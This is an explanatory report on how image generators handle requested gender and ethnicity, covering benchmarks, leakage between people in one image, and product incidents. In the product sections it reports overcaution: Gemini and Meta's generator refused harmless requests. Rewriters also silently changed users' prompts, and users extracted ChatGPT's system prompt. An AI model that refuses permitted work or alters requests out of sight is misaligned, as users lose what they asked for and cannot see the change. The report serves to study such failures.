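The researchers chose scenes for which Qwen-Image's neutral images leaned towards a stereotype. According to Qwen3-VL, only about a third of all candidate scenes met this criterion, so the 48.1% success rate can't be generalised to all counter-stereotypical requests.

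Selection can also exaggerate a default, because some scenes will have passed only because their three images happened to lean the same way. The researchers tested this by generating new images for 300 of the selected scenes. According to Qwen3-VL, 86.6% of these scenes leaned towards the stereotype in the original images, compared with 61.2% in the new ones. Some of the measured default was therefore due to chance, but most of it persisted.

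The gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical requests replicated better on the new images. In the scenes that had the strongest default in the original images, 97.6% of stereotypical requests and 51.9% of counter-stereotypical requests succeeded on the new ones. In 300 rejected scenes, most of which had no default, counter-stereotypical requests succeeded slightly more often (53.5%) than stereotypical ones (45.2%).

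The selection rule may have removed some of the worst failures. If Qwen-Image draws much the same man for all three prompts, the three ratings are nearly equal and $\Delta$ is close to zero, so the scene is dropped unless small differences in the ratings are enough to keep it. This probably didn't affect many scenes. Only 23 of the 300 rejected scenes sampled had any neutral image that showed the stereotype, which suggests about 220 among all rejected scenes.

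Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open generator from 2024, was not used in the selection and did worse. In scenes where all three of its own neutral images showed the stereotype, it followed 96.4% of stereotypical requests and 37.8% of counter-stereotypical ones. The counter-stereotypical requests produced the stereotype 47.6% of the time, more often than they produced the requested attribute. This is good evidence that the problem isn't specific to Qwen-Image, although two open models are a narrow basis for conclusions about generators in general.

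### What is known about closed generators

*IMPLICIT-Bench* also tests two newer commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, but only on neutral prompts. A VLM judged that 99.6% of GPT Image 2's pictures matched the prompt, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image. These figures don't measure how often the models show a requested gender or ethnicity, because a picture of either a man or a woman matches "a mover helping with relocation".

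The high figure suggests that GPT Image 2 follows prompts more closely in general, which should help with explicit requests. But its neutral images were slightly more stereotyped than Qwen-Image's, with average ratings of 3.49 and 3.39. In the odds model, the word may have a larger effect, but the default it has to change may also be stronger, so we can't predict the result without testing it.

Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral prompts, and for 44.0% of those in the race category. One prompt it refused all three times was about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. If a generator treats requests that specify gender or ethnicity the same way, the rendering rate among the pictures it returns could be high even if many users get no picture. Results should therefore list refusals separately.

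In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent generators, five of them closed, for images of bystanders of a stated gender, age or skin tone at accidents, fires and floods. They then compared how the groups behaved. Female bystanders helped in 55.6% of the images and male bystanders in 61.5%. These figures don't measure how often a bystander matched the description in the prompt.

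Neutral prompts in the same study show how strongly each model defaults to one gender. Averaged over the victim and the nearest bystander, the gender split was 28 percentage points from even (roughly 78 to 22) for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 45 points from even (about 95 to 5) for the open model Qwen-Image-2512. If this held for other scenes, a request for the less common gender would have a much weaker default to overcome in GPT Image 1.5.

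Two studies from 2025 offer some indirect evidence that demographic words strongly affect closed generators. xAI's Grok-2 mostly drew men as chief executives and software engineers, but when Raza and colleagues asked for diversity, it often drew only women. It could therefore draw women in these roles reliably, although the prompts hadn't asked for a particular gender. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that phrases such as "for women" strongly changed the colour and style of objects drawn by GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4. The pictures contained no people, so they don't show whether the generators would draw the right person.

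### Portraits and scenes

Models seem to miss the requested gender or ethnicity much less often in plain portraits than in counter-stereotypical scenes. For example, FairFace's labels nearly always matched the simple prompts that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used. Some benchmark builders also report that nearly all their portraits matched the request, but they had filtered the images first.

Portraits show the face clearly and involve no job or activity that could bias the generator towards another group. The requested attributes also usually have some visible form, whereas many in *IMPLICIT-Bench* don't. These studies used different generators and labels, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure the effect of the scene alone.

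A further test in *IMPLICIT-Bench* does show that scenes matter, at least for defaults. For 246 subjects, the researchers had Stable Diffusion 3 draw the original scene, a second scene with the same subject, and a plain "photo of" the subject. A VLM could identify one of the two contrasted attributes in 33.3% of the original scenes and 24.5% of the plain pictures. The direction of the default also changed between scenes and plain pictures more than chance would explain. A generator's default for a plain picture, such as "a photo of a mover", is therefore a poor guide to its default for the same subject in a scene.

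Part of the reason is that scenes can hint at a gender or ethnicity. Another language model checked the neutral prompts for 300 candidate scenes and found that only 37% had no cue towards either attribute, compared with 98% of the plain prompts. The hunting trophies on the office wall are one such cue. Both the trophies and the generator's defaults can make it less likely to draw a woman in that office when asked. A researcher could remove the trophies, but a study of how people react to a woman who hunts needs them, so someone has to check that the picture shows a woman.

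## How often models keep attributes apart when a scene has several people

When asked for "an Asian husband and a white wife", a generator may draw a white husband and an Asian wife. The picture then includes both requested genders and both ethnicities but pairs them incorrectly. Researchers call the matching of attributes to people or objects "binding", and they use "leakage" for cases where an attribute meant for one person changes how another looks.

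### How an attribute leaks

A generator divides the compressed image into small patches and updates all of them at every denoising step. For each patch, the network mixes in information from the words of the prompt and from the other patches, using a calculation called attention:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j \qquad\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $o_i$ is the mixture for patch $i$, $v_j$ is the information held by word or patch $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how well $j$ matches patch $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. Older generators calculate separate mixtures for words (cross-attention) and patches (self-attention). *Generative Models* (2026) explains that many newer ones use one calculation for words and patches together, so each word or patch can influence all the others.

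Suppose two blurry figures have begun to form, and the network is updating a patch on the husband's cheek. If "Asian" scores 5 for this patch and "white" scores 1, "Asian" gets 98% of their shared weight. But both words describe how a person looks, so both may match any patch of skin fairly well. If the scores are 2 and 1.5, the split is 62% to 38%, and the cheek gets a mixture. *MIFO* (2025) describes this blending and shows that it can also happen between patches. The wife's face resembles the husband's more than it resembles the wallpaper, so her patches take in information from his.

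*Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) measured how much figures in the same image influence each other in an older diffusion model. With two figures, the average influence of the other figure was 0.117, compared with 0.104 for the background. With three, it was 0.136 for the other figures and 0.100 for the background.

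The text encoder can fail to link attributes to the right people before image generation starts. Ideally, its numbers for "husband" would include "Asian" and its numbers for "wife" would include "white". According to *CCG Diffusion* (2026), the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion represents such pairings poorly because it learned to summarise whole sentences, while encoders built from language models do better. Newer generators should therefore make fewer of these mistakes, but the image patches can still influence each other.

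Strengthening the link between "Asian" and the husband isn't enough either, because the word can also spread to the wife. *CoBind* (2026) therefore strengthens each attribute's link to the person it describes and weakens its links to everyone else.

*MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides useful names for these errors. If a prompt asks for an Asian husband and a white wife, a swap produces a white husband and an Asian wife. In dominance, both look Asian or both look white. In blending, one person takes on features of both, which probably makes raters disagree about that person's ethnicity.

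### Which person is which

With one person in the picture, a rater only has to name the group. With two, someone also has to decide which figure is the husband. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of the couple, and raters agree on what they show:

| What the picture shows | Pictures | One Asian and one white person? | People drawn as requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian husband, white wife | 60 | Yes | 120 of 120 |
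| White husband, Asian wife | 15 | Yes | 0 of 30 |
| Both Asian | 15 | No | 15 of 30 |
| Both white | 10 | No | 10 of 20 |
| Total | 100 | 75 of 100 | 145 of 200 |

The groups are right in 75% of the pictures. The person-level rate, which counts each person separately, is 72.5%. The image-level rate, which requires both people to be right, is 60%. Researchers using the pictures to test how a VLM treats mixed couples need the image-level rate, because one wrong person makes a picture unusable.

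The gap between per-person accuracy and whole-picture accuracy widens as groups grow. If each person is shown correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, a picture of $n$ people is entirely correct with probability $p^n$. At 90% accuracy per person, this probability is 81% for two people and 66% for four.

Raters can easily identify a husband and a wife if the generator draws one man and one woman, and they can usually tell a doctor from a patient by their clothes. They can tell two friends apart only by position, so the prompt has to say who stands on the left. If the generator puts that friend on the right instead, it will seem to have swapped the friends' ethnicities.

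VLMs used to check images can also mix up attributes. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLMs on real photographs containing three to six similar people or objects, with questions such as "What color is the leftmost car?" Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an attribute or position that belonged to a different item in the group in 5.8% of its answers, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did so in 9.3%. The highest rate was 34.0%, for an old open model. About four in five of these mix-ups involved a direct neighbour. The questions concerned colours, including the colour of people's clothes, so the rates for ethnicity may differ. But a VLM that checks generated pictures of couples could still report a swap in a correct picture or miss a real one.

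Labelling a separate crop of each person should help, although it improved only some models in Xu and colleagues' tests. Human raters who don't see the prompt would need to label each figure's role as well as gender and ethnicity.

### Couples, teachers and soldiers

Luo and colleagues' benchmark covers 11 kinds of relationship, such as husband and wife, teacher and student, and general and soldier. The prompts also gave positions, such as "at left", to tie each identity to a role. *BIGbench*, the earlier version of the benchmark, breaks down the scores on explicit requests for the same eight open generators, all released by 2024. The table gives the lowest and highest score among the generators.

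| Type of prompt | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| One person: occupation | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| One person: characteristic, such as "rich" | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| Instructional pair, such as teacher and student | 80.1% | 92.8% |
| Hierarchical pair, such as general and soldier | 76.8% | 92.4% |
| Intimate pair: husband and wife, or two friends | 54.0% | 73.1% |

Drawing two people gives a model two chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the drop. PixArt-Σ, the best of the eight models, scored 98.1% on occupations. If it drew each person in a pair correctly at that rate, independently of the other, it would get 96% of pairs right, but it scored 73.1% on intimate pairs. The same calculation gives 85% for LCM-SDXL, the weakest model on intimate pairs, but it scored 54.0%.

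Leakage would explain the order of the last three rows. A general and a soldier, or a teacher and a student, often differ in age, clothing or place in the scene. A husband and wife, or two friends, tend to be adults of similar age standing close together, which makes it easier for the network to confuse their patches. Luo and colleagues suggest a different cause, a shortage of training pictures with varied groups of people, and both explanations may be true.

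Some of the failures may also be labelling errors. The human check of the benchmark's labelling model covered only the main person in each picture, so it provides little evidence of the model's accuracy on couples. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels are only approximate when a picture with several people is hard to judge.

In the best-known result, which comes from a single pair of prompts, all eight generators failed on "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could mostly draw "one White husband with one East-Asian wife". Journalists reported a similar problem with Meta's image generator in 2024.

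Leakage alone can't easily explain this, because both prompts contain the same two groups and roles, so random mixing should cause errors in both about equally often. *Diffusion Lens* (2024), which studied prompts such as "A green cat and a blue rocket", found that older models failed either because they were biased towards another colour for one of the objects or because they could draw each object correctly but not combine them. The errors with couples look more like the first case. If the generator's default for a mixed couple is a white husband and an Asian wife, only the prompt that reverses those roles has to work against the default. Luo and colleagues similarly attribute the result to a stereotype about East Asian men.

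Word order could also explain the pattern. "East Asian" comes first in the prompt that failed and second in the one that worked, so the generator may handle the first attribute badly or give too much weight to "White" when it comes last. Testing "one White wife with one East Asian husband" would separate the two explanations.

The evidence is also limited because four of the eight generators are SDXL and faster versions derived from it, and each generator made only eight pictures per prompt. If all 64 pictures failed, the average success rate for this prompt was very probably below 5%, but that doesn't show how often the generators would succeed with other mixed couples.

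### A second person can change the default

When a prompt doesn't specify a person's attributes, they can also depend on who else is in the picture. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested this with DALL·E 3. They prompted for 20 occupations stereotyped as male and 20 stereotyped as female, each alone, three times. They then prompted for all 800 ordered pairs, using the form "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". Because these prompts were neutral, the study measured the model's defaults, not how often it rendered requested attributes.

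For each person, three crowd workers in the United States or Britain chose between masculine traits, feminine traits and "cannot identify". Wan and Chang turned the answers into a score by giving each person +1 for matching the stereotype and −1 otherwise, then averaging. The score is easier to read when converted back into shares:

| | Drawn alone | Drawn in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Men among the occupations stereotyped as male | 35% | 75% |
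| Women among the occupations stereotyped as female | 75% | 73% |

People in stereotypically male jobs were mostly women when drawn alone, but mostly men when drawn next to someone in a stereotypically female job. The single-person shares are based on 60 pictures each, but the change of 40 percentage points is much too large to be chance. The effect was weaker for rank. Men made up 36% of people in senior roles such as manager when drawn alone, and 60% when drawn beside a junior colleague.

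DALL·E 3 is several generations old, and newer products may behave differently. The study design is still worth copying because it shows that a default measured on portraits may not hold in scenes with several people. In the odds model from the previous section, if a word multiplied the odds of showing a woman by 50, 99% of people in "male" jobs would be women when shown alone, but 94% would be when shown in pairs. Requests for "a female CEO" would fail about five times as often when the picture also included an assistant.

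Adding a second person to the image did not make gender harder for the workers to judge. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.88 for single people and 0.89 for pairs in the occupation test, and 0.92 for both in the test of rank. On the pairs, BLIP, an early model for answering questions about images, had almost no agreement with the workers, while the face classifier FairFace had good agreement with them.

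The workers judged whether "the CEO on the left" looked feminine or masculine, wording that assumed the CEO was on the left. If DALL·E 3 had put a male CEO on the right and a female assistant on the left, a worker who went by position would have recorded a female CEO. High agreement can't rule out this error, since all three workers read the same question.

### Newer generators

An image can't show the requested attributes for each person unless it has the right number of people. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 drew the requested number in about 90% of pictures and the open model Qwen-Image in about 80%. GPT-Image-1 gave everyone a different face about 85% of the time, and Qwen-Image 49%. If a prompt asks for two people of different ethnicities, giving them the same face would be a failure.

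Tian and colleagues tested six newer systems on a related task. They gave each system reference photographs of two to four people and a long description of the scene, then used software to measure whether each generated person looked too much like someone else's photograph. Google's Nano Banana Pro mixed up faces for 13.1% of people, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 did so for 12.8%. About a quarter of the images from each contained blended faces. The two systems mixed up clothing and general appearance much less often, for 3.4% and 4.7% of people respectively. The open model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 mixed up faces for 36.2% of people and appearance for 37.5%, and it swapped appearances in 22.9% of pictures.

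These are the most recent figures here for strong closed generators, and they show that leakage has become less common but still happens. They don't measure how often models render the requested ethnicity, because a face can come to resemble a neighbour's without changing its apparent group. Keeping two photographs apart is also a different task from following the words "Asian" and "white".

### Steering each person separately

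Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön developed a method that changes one person at a time inside the generator. They designed it for neutral prompts such as "a group of three nurses", which tend to produce people who look alike. Earlier methods push the whole picture towards one group, which can balance the totals over many pictures while making the people in each picture more alike.

Their method lets the open generator FLUX.1-Dev run normally for the first few of its 21 steps. It then uses the attention between patches to work out where each person is, and a small added network turns this into a mask $M_i$ for each person $i$. Each person gets a random combination of gender and race. For the next six steps, the generator makes its usual prediction $v$ and one extra prediction $v_i$ per person, with the text encoding shifted towards that person's assigned group. The method combines them as follows:

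$$v_{\text{final}} = v + \lambda \sum_i (v_i - v)\,M_i$$

The mask is 1 inside the person's outline and 0 elsewhere, so each shift affects only one person. The constant $\lambda$, set to 4, controls the strength of the shift. After these steps the generator finishes the picture as usual.

Diversity rose from 0.52 to 0.79 for FLUX.1-Dev and from 0.55 to 0.83 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, on a scale where 1 means the people in a picture are as varied as possible. One of the older methods lowered it to 0.29 and 0.32, respectively.

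To check whether each person received the assigned attributes, the paper compares FairFace's labels with the assignments in 445 pictures from FLUX.1-Dev. Measuring diversity isn't enough, because a picture in which two people have swapped attributes is just as diverse. The last column below is a rough calculation that assumes errors are independent.

| People in the picture | Race as assigned | Gender as assigned | Pictures with every race right |
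|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.3% | 89.6% | 71% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 38% |
| 4 | 64.3% | 72.0% | 17% |

If errors were independent, a method that gets race right for nearly two people in three would get it right for all four people in a group in perhaps one picture in six. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult pictures. The per-person figures also depend on the prompts. In a smaller test with eight occupations, race was right for 73.3% of people in pictures of two.

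Poor masks explain some of the errors in groups of four. When a stronger program drew the masks from a finished version of the picture, accuracy on race rose from 64.3% to 70.1%. It did not rise in groups of two or three, so most of the errors must come from the steering itself or from FairFace's labels.

Strong defaults were harder to change. Gender among CEOs stayed almost completely one-sided, with an imbalance score of 0.987 out of 1 both before and after steering. The racial imbalance score for CEOs fell from 0.907 to 0.288.

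The paper's separate test of FairFace used groups in which everyone had the same gender and race, so it can't reveal whether gender or race leaks from one person to another.

The method also ignores explicit requests. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön note that it would redistribute genders and races even for "four male doctors". Users can replace the random assignments with their own, which might help with the Asian husband and the white wife, but the masks show only where each person is, so someone would still have to tell the program which figure is the husband.

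## What was observed in released products

Luo and colleagues used fixed prompts to test whether open models could show an East Asian husband with his white wife. In April 2024, journalists who chose their prompts as they went along found much the same failure in a Meta product on Instagram.

### Mixed couples in Meta's generator

On 3 April 2024, Mia Sato reported in The Verge article *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man* that only one of dozens of attempts to get a picture of an East Asian person with a white partner or friend had worked. The prompt was "Asian woman with Caucasian husband", and the next picture from the same prompt showed two Asian people again. A request for a South Asian man with a Caucasian wife also worked once and then failed.

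Other newsrooms repeated the test. Gizmodo, a technology site, never got an image of an Asian man with a white woman. Thorbecke's CNN article, *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, reports that a request for a Black woman with a white husband produced images of Black couples. After many attempts, the tool drew a white man with a Black woman and a white man with an Asian woman. It refused when asked simply for an interracial couple.

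In the failures Sato and Thorbecke describe, both people in the image belong to the group the prompt named first. "Asian woman with Black friend" produced two Asian women, and a request for a Black woman and her Asian friend produced two Black women. This looks like the error Tian and colleagues call dominance. A default of white husbands with Asian wives may explain the open models' failures, but it can't explain these, because requests for that couple also failed. None of the failed prompts in the two articles named the white person first, which would have been an obvious next test.

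When CNN asked for comment, Meta pointed to a blog post from the previous September, which said the company was taking steps to reduce bias. By 10 April, "Asian man and white woman" and two similar prompts had started working, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* (2024). The woman's apparent race varied when the prompt mentioned a wedding day, and NextShark could not get a picture of the couple with a child. Meta had not explained the change, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had altered the image model or the way the product handled prompts.

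The reports are good evidence that real users encountered this failure, because several people did so independently. But they can't provide a rendering rate, because "dozens" is not an exact count and Sato kept trying prompts of the kind that had failed. Even an exact rate from 3 April would have been out of date a week later.

### Black doctors and white children

Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens kept better counts for a 2023 commentary in *The Lancet Global Health*. They wanted pictures that reversed the "white saviour" cliché of aid photography, so they asked version 5.1 of the commercial generator Midjourney for Black African doctors treating white children. Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), a story by the broadcaster NPR, gives the numbers:

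| Request | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors caring for white children | Over 350 | White doctors in 22, by Alenichev's estimate; children almost always Black |
| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | White men in beads and bold prints in 25; a Black healer with a white child in one |
| HIV patients receiving care | 150 | 148 Black patients and two white ones |

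The last row shows a default, since "HIV patient receiving care" doesn't specify ethnicity. The other two rows show rendering failures. The single healer was the only Black figure in the experiment who was caring for a white child.

If each of the 350 pictures had one doctor and one child, roughly 94% of the doctors and almost none of the children matched the request. Counting each person separately would give a rendering rate of nearly 50%, even though almost no picture showed both people as requested.

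Alenichev told NPR that this was not a rigorous study, and the sources differ slightly on how often the children were dark-skinned. NPR's text says "almost always" and a caption says "always", while *Perpetuating Prejudice*, from Peeters Grietens's employer, the Institute of Tropical Medicine, reports dark-skinned patients in all of more than 300 attempts. If none of 350 pictures showed a white child, the true success rate for these prompts was very probably below 1%. An informal test can therefore establish a rate, but only for one family of prompts on one version of one product.

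Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but errors appeared when a prompt combined them. Some images completely reversed the races requested. The Ethox Centre at Oxford describes a picture of a white doctor helping Black children, made from a prompt for a Black doctor helping white children.

The team's wording may have contributed. They meant "African" to describe the doctor, but the word also suggests a place, and most children in a clinic in Africa would be Black. A prompt for a Black doctor treating white children in Norway would have helped separate the effect of the setting from the stereotype about who helps whom.

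Midjourney did not respond to NPR's questions. Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, had a related problem with the product. Afegbua asked for an "elegant African man on the runway" and got people who looked poor and ragged. The pictures improved after Afegbua supplied about 40 photographs as examples. Measuring how often the pictures showed African people would have missed this problem, because the error was in how the people were portrayed and not in their ethnicity.

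### Gemini's historical figures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app added demographic variety that users had not requested. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) mentions images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with complaints that the app refused to draw white people. The evidence was pictures that users had chosen to post, with no record of how many attempts it took to get them.

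Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024, about three weeks after the feature launched. The next day, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

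Raghavan's standard was that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. The veterinarian prompt states an ethnicity, but a historical prompt such as "a Viking" only implies one. A generator can therefore follow every word of the historical prompt and still draw a person the user didn't intend.

Google later let users generate images of people again. Its newer generator produced images of almost only white people for Balestri's neutral prompts, so the 2024 Gemini images are a very poor guide to its output.

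### Prompts rewritten out of sight

Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the image model or the prompts sent to it. OpenAI has been more open about this. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without naming race or gender. The technique worked "at the system level", meaning in the product around the image model.

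ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts for DALL·E 3 served the same purpose. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the people in early users' images were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions. Rewriting can also reduce leakage. When a prompt specified that a guitarist was Asian but didn't give the violinist's ethnicity, the violinist tended to look Asian too. A rewritten prompt could specify both.

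OpenAI warned that rewriting a prompt may alter its meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none. The company's bias evaluations for DALL·E 3 checked whether ChatGPT had changed the right prompts and which races and genders it had added, but not whether the images showed those attributes.

Users obtained ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E 3 by asking it for them. In *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, The Decoder considers the text genuine because different accounts received the same wording. The version printed in its article *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* required ChatGPT to state the descent and gender of every person in an image. It also said that "all of a given OCCUPATION should not be the same gender or race". Choices were supposed to be "grounded in reality", which might prevent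 an unrealistic depiction of a Viking, but ChatGPT had to judge what was realistic.

A mismatch between request and picture can therefore arise in two places, and some errors are invisible to the user:

| User's request | Prompt the image model receives | Picture | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A male nurse | A male nurse in a ward | A woman | The image model ignored "male" |
| A male nurse | A female nurse in a ward | A woman | The rewriter changed the request |
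| A male nurse | A female nurse in a ward | A man | Both failed, and the user sees no error |
| A nurse | A male nurse in a ward | A woman | The image model ignored "male", and the user sees no error |

ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before sending them to DALL·E 3 and let users see the rewritten version, so the image model could be tested separately. *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations* (Spennemann, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of 640 pictures of librarians and curators. The rewritten prompt specified a gender for 79 of them, and DALL·E 3 drew a different gender in five (6.3%). With so few pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

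Spennemann then compared other details in 430 pictures with their rewritten prompts. DALL·E 3 got 15.6% of 710 specified attributes wrong. Glasses, name tags and clipboards were usually right, but age was wrong in 34.5% of the curator pictures whose prompts gave an age. ChatGPT estimated the ages from the pictures, so some of those errors may be labelling mistakes. All the pictures predate March 2025, when OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT.

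If a prompt rewriter keeps the requested gender in 95 of 100 prompts and the image model follows it in 94% of those, both steps work for about 89 of the 100 prompts, a lower success rate than either step has alone.

### How much accuracy a diversity instruction costs

After the Gemini episode, researchers measured over-correction with fixed sets of prompts. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoFaiR, a benchmark built from 756 groups of participants in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States. A language model used Wikipedia passages to list which races or genders had taken part. The researchers then prompted DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of each group, with and without an added instruction to show diverse people.

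FairFace labelled the faces. The main score for race checks each of FairFace's seven racial groups and asks whether the picture was right to include it or leave it out:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups rightly shown} + \text{groups rightly absent}}{7}$$

If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and Latino faces, one group is rightly shown and four are rightly absent, so the score is 5/7, or 71%. The results for DALL·E 3 were:

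| Text added to the prompt | Accuracy for race |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| People should come from diverse racial groups | 56.6% |
| Anyone can have this role, whatever their skin colour or race | 56.4% |
| The same sentence about roles, plus historical facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% |

Either diversity instruction alone lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points, from about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong to about three. That is a modest change compared with the errors it made without an instruction. DALL·E 3 was doing what the longer prompt asked, so the fault lies with adding such a sentence to every request. Adding the historical facts more than made up for the loss, which suggests that better prompt rewriting can correct the errors caused by crude rewriting.

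FairFace probably causes some of the errors in all four rows. If it mislabels 5% of faces and each picture has ten faces, about 40% of pictures will contain at least one wrong label, and a single wrong label can add a group to the count. The differences between rows are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

The top row may also include diversity instructions. Wan, Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity*, a developer reports that this interface also added ethnicity to prompts. If that happened here, the experiment compared one diversity instruction with two, and the full negative effect could be larger.

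The results for gender are less certain because the paper lists the same four scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion under one of the two instructions, which is probably a copying error. Under the other instruction, DALL·E 3's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 69.7%.

Two human annotators checked 130 of the benchmark's entries and judged about 93% of them correct. Their kappa for race was 1.00, but they were checking historical facts rather than labeling generated pictures, so their agreement provides no evidence about FairFace's labels.

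### Too little diversity and too much

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of error with the DivBench benchmark. It has 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "Maasai person". Nine generators made 100 pictures per prompt, and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, labelled them.

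Precision is the share of the groups drawn that the prompt allows. If a set of popes includes both men and women, precision for gender is 50%, because only one of the two genders is correct. Recall is the share of the allowed groups that the generator draws. If every farmer is a man, recall for gender is 50%, because women can be farmers too. A generator that always draws white men can have high precision on popes but poor recall on farmers.

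Nearly all the generators had high precision and low recall, so too little diversity was the more common fault. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, had the best recall but more often added groups that the prompt ruled out. Friedrich and colleagues also tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Random steering towards different groups increased diversity but changed people who should have stayed the same. The best remedy was to have a language model decide which attributes the prompt left open and add suitable values to the prompt.

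The generators tended to do better on words such as "firewoman", which state the gender, than on "pope", which requires background knowledge. Precision on DivBench is therefore not the rate at which generators show explicitly requested attributes. Some prompts are also debatable, such as "olympic medal winner", which is assigned a race although people of any race can win a medal. The category has only 20 prompts, so each one can noticeably affect the result.

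Firefly showed a similar problem with medical prompts. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, a 2025 study of four products, Firefly and Meta's generator showed both men and women with prostate cancer and with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The study attributes this mainly to training data. A hidden instruction to vary gender would produce the same pictures, so the pictures alone can't show which explanation is right.

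### Products in 2026

Users have continued to complain that image tools alter their instructions about people. *ChatGPT image bias*, published in the newsletter Popular AI (2026) in November 2026, described such cases and advised users to check the rewritten prompt wherever a product shows it. But its evidence covers several generations of tools, including old instructions that may no longer apply, so it can't establish how often today's ChatGPT changes a requested gender or ethnicity.

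Recent tests of default outputs suggest that over-correction is not the usual problem now. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, a 2026 study of four widely used generators, found that they depicted anaesthetists and other hospital specialists mostly as light-skinned men. If these products still add diversity instructions to prompts, the instructions had little effect on those images.

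## How benchmarks built from generated images check their pictures

Benchmark builders have to find the images that don't match their prompts before testing begins, because a benchmark may contain tens of thousands of generated people and the VLM being tested isn't given the prompts. By contrast, someone who asks an image generator for a male nurse and gets a woman can see the mistake and try again.

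These benchmarks usually consist of matched pictures, such as a Black doctor and a white doctor in the same consulting room, and researchers attribute any difference in the VLM's answers to race. If both doctors look white, a VLM asked what each should earn will probably suggest similar salaries, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the VLM is unbiased. If the Black doctor has a shabbier coat, the coat may explain a difference in the suggested salaries.

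### Twelve versions of one construction worker

*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) was the largest benchmark of this kind when it was built. Its captions, such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", combine 260 occupations with six races and two genders. Each set has 12 pictures, one for every combination of race and gender. Other sets vary physical characteristics, such as tattoos or age.

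Changing one word in a prompt normally changes the whole picture, including the background. To prevent this, the researchers used Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique that makes the pictures in a set share some of the attention weights that link words to parts of the image. Sharing the weights for more denoising steps keeps the pictures more alike but limits how much the person can change. No single setting suits every caption, so the researchers generated 100 candidates per caption with randomly chosen settings, 5.4 million pictures in all, and discarded most of them.

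| Stage | What a set needs to pass | Race-and-gender sets left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 104,000 |
| CLIP similarity | Each picture scores at least 0.2 against its caption, and the pictures are similar enough to each other | 13,147 |
| Unsafe content | A classifier finds nothing unsuitable | 13,035 |
| Detectable attributes | CLIP recognises the gender in all 12 pictures and the race in at least nine | 7,936 |

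In the last filter, CLIP counts as recognising a group if the phrase for it, such as "a female person", scores highest. The team labelled 100 sets by hand, then chose the thresholds of 12 and nine to give similar decisions.

### What the 97.5% measures

To measure accuracy, Howard and colleagues examined 1,200 pictures, 100 for each combination of race and gender, from sets that had passed the first two filters. They judged 90.8% to be correct in occupation, gender and race. In 5.2% they couldn't tell the gender, usually because the person was facing away. Another 2.2% did not show a requested woman, 0.8% did not show a requested man, and in 1.0% the person was out of frame or focus.

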